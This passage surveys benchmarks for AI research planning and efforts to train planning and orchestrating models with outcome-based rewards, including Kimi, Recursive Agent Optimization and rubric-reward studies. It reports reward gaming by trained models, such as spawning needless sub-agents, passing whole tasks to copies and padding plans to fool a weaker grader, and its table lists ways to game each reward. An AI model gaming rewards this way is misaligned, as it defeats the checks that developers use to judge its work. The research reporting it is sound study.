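Published papers provide a standard that takes less work to produce, since somebody has already planned the research. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) used 200 prominently featured papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI model extracted the research idea from each paper's abstract. The models being tested saw only the idea and wrote a plan covering earlier work, methods, experiments and resources.

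A second model marked each plan using yes-or-no questions drawn from the full paper. For example, one paper measured how much worse a model's answers become after a user tricks it into ignoring its safety training, and one question was whether the plan would analyse how this decline depends on task difficulty. A plan's score is the share of "yes" answers, averaged over five sections. On ten plans that people had also marked, the model's answers matched theirs on 91% of the questions.

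GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did best on Idea2Plan, although both are now well behind the frontier. Letting the models search for and read other papers didn't improve their plans. Idea2Plan separates planning from coding, because nobody carries out the plans. But people supplied the idea, and the score rewards coverage. A plan that lists 20 experiments can earn a "yes" for each one that the original researchers ran, and loses nothing for the rest. The score therefore doesn't test whether a model can choose which three experiments to run when a team has chips for only three.

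*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models more freedom. Six models read the literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which the study compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed the tasks and methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the concrete approaches.

Judging proposals by whether they match human papers would count a brilliant idea as a mistake if nobody else had thought of it. To check for this, experts rated proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so most of these seem to have been weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The experts could still have undervalued a few unusual ones, because nobody ran the proposed experiments.

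Another small trial used citations to measure the value of a paper. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Models then read summaries of the papers' methods, with the results removed, and chose one from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the ranking, even when told that citations were the only goal.

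Citations depend on more than the quality of an idea. A well-known laboratory can attract citations for average work, and a useful dataset may get more citations than a deeper result. A short summary may also leave out the detail that made a method work. The models' failure is therefore only weak evidence of poor judgment.

### Comparing ideas with results

Experimental results can give a more factual answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Researchers had already run the experiments, so each pair had a known right answer.

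A model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, with access to earlier papers, was right 77% of the time. Ordinary models of the period did no better than chance. On a set of ideas about language processing, the trained system was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. The study tests only prediction, not whether a model can think of either idea or decide whether the benchmarks are the right ones.

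Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on a harder version of this task, predicting an experiment's actual score. They used 1,173 experiments from their own study and showed the models the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because identical runs produce different scores. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest achievable error.

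Neither study shows whether ideas that look good as proposals still look good once someone carries them out. In an earlier study of language-processing research, experts rated models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. After that work, the models' ideas no longer had an advantage, as Kanke notes. Because the assignment was random, the human ideas didn't systematically go to better researchers. The models in that study are now old, but the finding casts doubt on any benchmark that evaluates only proposals, including TASTE.

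In Kanke's study, six models proposed 415 experiments. Separate agents attempted all of them, including those the models had ranked last, and every model's experiments went to the same two executors. Experiments from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were as likely to be sound as those from GPT-6.1 Sol. But only 38% of GPT-6 Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. A test of execution alone would have missed this difference.

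The study also shows that a factual answer can depend on how the question is framed. Four sets of proposals included nearly the same experiment, and reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three passed with a success threshold of a five-percentage-point difference, but the fourth failed because it had set the threshold at eight.

### What should count as a right answer?

| Standard | What it can show | Main weakness | When the answer arrives |
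|---|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | Which proposal experienced people would choose | Experts often disagree, and can agree and be wrong | Within hours |
| Match with published papers | Whether a plan resembles what researchers did | Good ideas that nobody pursued count as mistakes | After publication |
| Citations | Which work other researchers mentioned | Reputation and fashion affect them | After a year or more |
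| Experimental results | Which method scored higher | Somebody has to choose the measure | After days or weeks |
| Project outcome | Whether the work was worth doing | Luck matters, and nobody sees how the rejected projects would have gone | After months or years |

Expert preferences can differ from experimental results. The researchers in TASTE agreed 77% of the time, but the experts who predicted which of two ideas would score higher did no better than chance. The two groups judged different material, and TASTE includes only the clearest cases. Even so, the comparison suggests that people can agree on what good research looks like without knowing what will work. A model that imitated their judgments perfectly would make the same mistakes.

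Baig and colleagues also studied why their researchers disagreed. About 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts that experiments could settle, such as whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments cannot resolve these disagreements, although a team can state its priorities in advance. A further 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

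Project outcomes are the measure closest to what a team cares about, but they depend on luck as well as on the quality of the plan. Suppose better planning raises the share of projects that produce something useful from 30% to 45%. A study would need about 160 projects from each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement. Few organisations run that many comparable projects.

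Benchmarks should therefore use different standards for different parts of planning. Results are the best standard for judging how well experiments are chosen and interpreted, because they arrive quickly and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the proposal. To judge the choice of research question, a benchmark will probably have to combine expert judgment with later outcomes and report how much the experts disagreed.

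### Crossing planners with executors

Even a good measure of project outcomes can't show by itself whether a project succeeded because of its plan or its execution. Researchers can separate the two by pairing each of several planners with each of several executors. The scores below are invented.

| | Weaker coding agent | Stronger coding agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
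| Planner B | 50 | 74 | 62 |
| Average | 45 | 67 | 56 |

An ordinary benchmark might compare planner A paired with the weaker executor against planner B paired with the stronger one. The scores would differ by 34 points, but with only those two scores, readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from planning and how much from execution. The full table shows that, on average, the better planner adds 12 points and the better executor adds 22.

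Planner B leads by 10 points with the weaker agent and 14 with the stronger one, so there is also an interaction between planner and agent. Planner B may be proposing experiments that the weaker agent can't carry out properly. If the lead had shrunk with the stronger agent, that agent might have been repairing planner A's bad plans. Researchers would need to run each combination several times to tell a real interaction from noise.

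Published studies cover parts of this design. Jaffe and Sherburn compared many planners with a single executor, which fills one column of the table. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 both plan and execute. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate coding agent, so dividing the roles doesn't seem to make the planner look worse than it is. Kanke used two executors but alternated them between papers, so a planner's results with each executor also depend on which papers that executor received.

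A fuller version could use three planners (a human expert, a strong model and a weaker one), two coding agents and eight problems, with two attempts at each combination, for a total of 96 attempts. In TasteVal, an attempt cost an average of $282 with the best model as the planner and $9,123 with a human expert. At those prices the study would cost about $310,000, 94% of it for the 32 attempts that need an expert. An expert who has seen a problem can't approach it afresh, so each problem would need at least four experts, one for each attempt they plan.

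The researchers should run two versions of the study. In one, the planner writes a complete plan and never sees the results. In the other, it sees each result and can change the plan. Comparing the two would show how much the planner gains from interpreting results. This matters because Anthropic's automated researchers did worse when Claude had written detailed plans in advance.

This design still sets the problem in advance. To test framing too, the researchers could give every planner the same budget and a broad aim, such as improving the training data for a team's next model. One planner might study data mixtures, another might remove duplicates, and a third might conclude that the current data is good enough. The researchers would then train a model of the same size on each recommended dataset and compare the models on tests chosen beforehand.

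The planners would have asked different questions, but their answers could be compared on the same measure. The final training runs would be the main expense, so only a few planners could take part. The researchers would still have chosen the aim and the tests, so a planner would get no credit for realising that the team's real problem was its training code.

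## Can rewarding results train models to plan research?

Developers already use outcome-based reinforcement learning to teach models to divide search tasks, because a program or another model can check the answer within minutes. Whole research projects are much harder to train on because each attempt is expensive and it is hard to tell from the final result which decisions were good. Researchers have therefore tried rewards that cost less to produce, such as marks for a written plan, but these don't measure whether the project worked.

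### One reward for many decisions

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward for the final result. Training then makes the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across these attempts. In the simplest form, every choice in an attempt receives the same advantage.

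Suppose a model attempts the data-mixture project eight times and makes the right recommendation in three. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the mean and each failure is 0.375 below it. In one failed attempt, the model recommended a new mixture that turned out to be worse. It may have split the project badly, so that the agent that fitted the trend never learned which runs had crashed. Alternatively, the brief may have omitted the learning rate, the training script may have had a bug, or the model may have mistaken noise for a gain. Training discourages all the decisions in that attempt equally, including the good ones.

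Suppose a project succeeds only if the split into tasks, the briefs, the execution and the interpretation are all right, and each is right 80% of the time, independently. The project then succeeds 41% of the time. The split was right in 66% of the failures, so penalising the model when a project fails usually penalises a good split.

These errors average out over enough attempts, because good splits appear in every success but only some failures. But the number of attempts needed can be large. If a better split raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%, a trainer would need nearly 400 attempts with each split to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longer projects make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the signal for any single decision becomes less reliable as the number of decisions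 grows. Academic studies mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports up to 4,000 coordinated steps for its model Kimi K2.6. The studies may therefore overstate how well their methods would work at that length.

A trainer can isolate the effect of a decision by trying several alternatives from the same starting point. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a system that does this for an orchestrator's plans while keeping the agents that carry them out unchanged. Doing this for the data-mixture project would mean running everything after the split once for each alternative, which multiplies the compute needed.

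### What would training on whole projects cost?

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study used about $18,000 of compute. At that price, 10,000 training attempts would cost about $180 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading model from scratch.

Ten thousand attempts is a realistic number. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 16 tasks at a time with eight attempts at each, or 128 attempts per update. One of its shorter experiments ran for 100 updates, or 12,800 attempts. Time would also be a problem. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study worked for five days, so even with 128 such projects running at once, 10,000 attempts would take about 13 months.

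Smaller projects would save most of the money. An attempt at one of TasteVal's one-chip problems cost an average of $282 with the best model as planner, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $2.8 million. A model could learn a lot from these attempts about choosing and interpreting experiments. But somebody has already framed each problem, and no attempt ends with a full-size run, so the model would never find out whether its extrapolation was wrong. It might also learn to rely on trying many ideas that are cheap to test, which a team with only one large check run can't do.

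*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports discouraging results from a still smaller version. A model proposed ways to improve existing training code, a system ran each idea, and the result served as the reward. The average reward rose during training, but the best result did not. A research team usually wants the best idea from a batch, so a better average is of limited use.

The reward formula may partly explain this. For pre-training a small language model, the reward was 1 divided by the model's loss, or zero if the code failed. Reducing the loss from a typical 3.3 to 3.2 would raise the reward from 0.303 to 0.313, whereas avoiding a crash would raise it from zero to 0.303, a gain about 32 times as large, so a model could do well by proposing safe, simple changes.

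### Training an orchestrator to work in parallel

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5, an earlier model than K2.6. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that the company froze the sub-agents and updated only the orchestrator. The final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did well, so rewarding all of them for it would have reinforced some bad work and penalized some good work. Freezing the sub-agents avoids this. But the orchestrator's own decisions are still rewarded together, so a low reward doesn't show whether it split the task badly or briefed a sub-agent badly.

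The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their tasks. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything itself. But r_parallel encouraged it to launch many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, so the company added r_finish. An orchestrator could still earn r_finish by handing out trivial tasks. The company reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that only the final result counted by the end.

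Moonshot AI also limited the number of "critical steps". Each stage's count is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps. Splitting the 30-step job evenly between two sub-agents would reduce the count to 16, but adding a fourth sub-agent with a short job would not change it.

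On searches that gather many items, the team of agents was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its items that were right with the share of the right items it found, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of simply having sub-agents.

Speed is also a questionable goal for research. An orchestrator can save critical steps by starting all the proxy runs at once, but a good planner might run the smallest models first and use their results to choose the other runs.

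### Rewarding each level of delegation

The method in *Recursive Agent Optimization* trains one model to act at every level. An agent can launch a copy of itself on part of its task, and that copy can launch others. Each agent receives its own reward:

R = s + λ × (the share of its immediate sub-agents that succeeded)

Here s is the agent's own success, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task while two of its three sub-agents succeed receives 1 + 0.4 × ⅔, or about 1.27. A sub-agent that did good work in a failed project still earns a reward, which eases the credit problem. In a crafting game, agents rewarded individually solved 89% of tasks, compared with 79% when every agent received the reward for the whole task.

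The bonus depends on the share of sub-agents that succeed, because Gandhi and colleagues found that rewarding the number led agents to launch more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks. The agents' success rate collapsed after about 40 updates.

Using the share doesn't stop an agent from passing on its whole task. Under the formula, an agent would receive 1.4 for giving everything to a copy that succeeds, but only 1 for doing the same work itself. In the web-research experiments, the researchers removed this incentive by setting λ to zero and had another AI model judge each delegated task. They told this model to fail an agent that repeatedly forwarded nearly the same goal without doing or dividing any of the work, even if the final answer was right. Rewording the goal didn't count as dividing it. A limit on the number of levels of delegation also kept agents from passing a task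 down forever.

When the trained agents delegated in the crafting game, where many items can be made independently, 84% of launches ran at the same time as others. In web research, where each question tends to depend on the last answer, fewer than 2% did.

Delegation helped most on difficult tasks. The crafting agents trained only on tasks of medium difficulty, yet solved 88% of the hard ones, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone. The solo model solved only 48% even when it had 25 attempts at each task and any success counted. In web research, the delegating agents answered 20 of 50 test questions and the solo agent answered 12, but the delegating agents took about 18 times as long on the questions that both answered. On an easy email-search task, the advantage of delegating disappeared as training went on.

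A program can check whether an agent has crafted an item. In the data-mixture project, a program can likewise confirm that the frozen data exists and that all 24 runs finished. But it is harder to check whether an agent interpreted the trend correctly, so the reward for that would depend on a judge's opinion.

### Learning delegation by imitation

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) taught delegation by imitation instead. The researchers first wrote detailed instructions for an orchestrator on when to delegate and what to put in a brief. Each brief had to explain why the subtask mattered, what the team already knew and which directions it had ruled out. Models followed these instructions on a set of research questions, and the researchers kept the orchestrator's record only if the final answer was correct. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce those records.

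The final answers therefore influenced which examples the model saw, but the training wasn't outcome-based because the model received no reward for its own attempts. It learned to predict the next word of somebody else's successful attempt, and it learned nothing from failures because the researchers had discarded them. Selecting by outcome also leaves part of the credit problem unsolved, since a record that splits the task poorly stays in the training data if its answer happened to be right. The researchers did remove some obvious faults, such as invented citations and repeated identical searches.

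The SearchSwarm model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Its base model scored 43.4, but without delegation or any other way of managing a long context, so the gain can't all be credited to the imitation training. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, another model in its size class, had already scored 67.9.

Imitation needs far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning, but somebody has to supply good examples. For search, the researchers could write down what good delegation looks like and check the answers. A company could try the same with records of its own research projects, but it would have far fewer examples, and many would leave out the reasons for the most important choices.

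### Rewards that don't require running the project

Researchers have also tried rewards that are available before anyone carries out a plan.

| Reward | What it measures | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks against a rubric | How many requirements, taken from a published paper, a plan meets | Add details and experiments that impress the grader but waste effort |
| Predicted citations | Whether an idea resembles work that other researchers cite | Choose fashionable topics and promise too much |
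| Predicted results | What another model expects an experiment to score | Propose experiments that the other model overrates |

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans using 6,872 machine-learning papers. AI models extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each paper. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools, and one requirement was that the method should determine automatically when to stop revising them. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the original model then graded the plan against the requirements. It counted a requirement as met only if that part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

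Machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and also judged them sounder. But they favored the trained model in only 44% of comparisons on how clear the plan was to follow, and 36% on feasibility. A planner like this might keep adding sensible checks to the proxy study until the study no longer fitted into four weeks.

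Goel and colleagues saw signs of gaming during training. Early versions wrote much longer plans, because a longer plan is likely to cover more requirements, so they limited plans to 750 words. The grader's marks rose throughout training, but after about 120 updates a stronger model's marks stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have fooled the weaker grader. The researchers therefore used the version from update 100. A developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger model to check the grader against and would need human experts instead. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they would have led to better research.

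A rubric requires a goal that somebody has already chosen. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to train models to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Each model was given pairs of papers from the same field and period, about 720,000 in all, and was rewarded for using the titles and abstracts to pick the paper with more citations. This training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 70% to 83%. Accuracy also improved on papers published after the training period. It still improved when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the model had learned more than which authors are famous.

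The researchers then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each paper, the second model wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. Three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the judge had no citation training, the figure was still 73%, so most of the gain didn't depend on learning from citations. As with the rubrics, nobody tested the ideas, so a model could win these comparisons by writing a more exciting abstract.

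Predicted results are closer to what a team cares about. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on another model's predictions of how experiments will turn out, which reduces the number of real runs, although the predictor still needs real data. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested such predictors on over 2,600 experiments that had used more than 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 66 hours each. Giving the predictors knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27.

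Random errors in the predictions would mostly average out, but consistent ones would not. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a systematic error in the training signal limits how good a model can become, however long it trains. If a predictor always overrated code-heavy data mixtures, a planner trained on its predictions would learn to recommend them. Occasional real runs could reveal the error, as long as the team chose some of them at random instead of running only the experiments that the predictor rated highly.

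### Will research judgment yield to training?

The argument that rewarding results will train models to plan research rests partly on precedent. Anthropic points out that models once couldn't explain why a joke is funny or solve linguistic riddles, and later became good at both. Incremental work also gives a model frequent feedback, and Anthropic expects such work to produce most progress. On this view, a model can learn to design a test or spot a faulty result on small problems and use the same habits on large ones, without needing thousands of complete frontier projects.

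Programming provides some support for this. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports training a model by reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, including one whose tasks take several hours, longer than anything in its training. On that benchmark, it went from solving one task in 20 to five in 20. In the newly solved tasks that the researchers read, the trained model followed the whole specification. It also built its own standard of correctness when the task didn't supply one, which a researcher needs to do too.

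The opposing argument is that research judgment lacks the feedback that made other skills trainable. Mathematics and programming offer huge numbers of problems whose answers a program can check quickly, but a company might run only a few frontier projects a year, each taking months, with results that partly depend on luck. Methods also change, so a lesson from last year's projects may be wrong by the time a model has learned it. Human preferences are available sooner, but experts disagreed about many of the proposals in TASTE. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods could produce good judgment about which problems to work on.

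People learn research judgment from far fewer than 10,000 projects, so scarce feedback doesn't make learning it impossible. But an advisor also tells a student why a plan is weak, which is much more informative than a single number. Goel and colleagues suggest that future training could use the grader's written comments as well as its marks. This might help with the credit problem, because a comment can identify the brief that omitted the learning rate. The comments would be only as good as the grader's understanding of the project.

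The two positions may each be right about a different part of planning. Once somebody has framed a problem, a model that chooses the next experiment can get feedback within hours or days. The best models already do this well, and training will probably continue to improve them. Feedback is much weaker for deciding whether the data-mixture question deserves four weeks of a team's time, and outcome rewards alone probably won't teach models to do that soon.

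Another gap is training an orchestrator to decide when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang found no method in a collection of 84 works that explicitly used reinforcement learning for this. In research, a poor decision about when to stop can make a team abandon a good idea too early or waste a month on a bad one.

### Does delegation learned on search tasks transfer to ML projects?

None of these studies tested whether an orchestrator trained on search tasks becomes better at running an ML project. Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task and left transfer between tasks to future work. They also note that their subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task, whereas many real projects divide into different kinds of work, such as implementation, debugging and checking.

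The indirect evidence is more encouraging:

- **Delegation.** *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) reports that a trained orchestrator kept its lead over other systems on benchmarks unlike its training tasks, and that the lead was largest there.
- **Written plans.** A model that Goel and colleagues trained on medical research goals improved its rubric marks on machine-learning goals by 15%.
- **Choosing experiments.** In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, predictors with knowledge from the same research setting raised the best gain that an agent found by 15.8%. Knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

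The last result is the closest to real ML research, but it doesn't show that practice at web search would help, because both kinds of knowledge came from ML experiments. Moonshot AI also made Kimi K3, the model that gained most clearly from sub-agents in the tests by Ding and colleagues, but nobody has shown that training on parallel search caused that gain.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a model from before and after its training on search tasks and having both versions direct the same coding agent on ML problems. If each version made ten attempts at each of eight problems, the 160 attempts would cost only about $45,000 at TasteVal's average price. If the trained version did better, the researchers could read its briefs and its choices of experiment to see whether it had learned to divide research or only to keep more agents busy.
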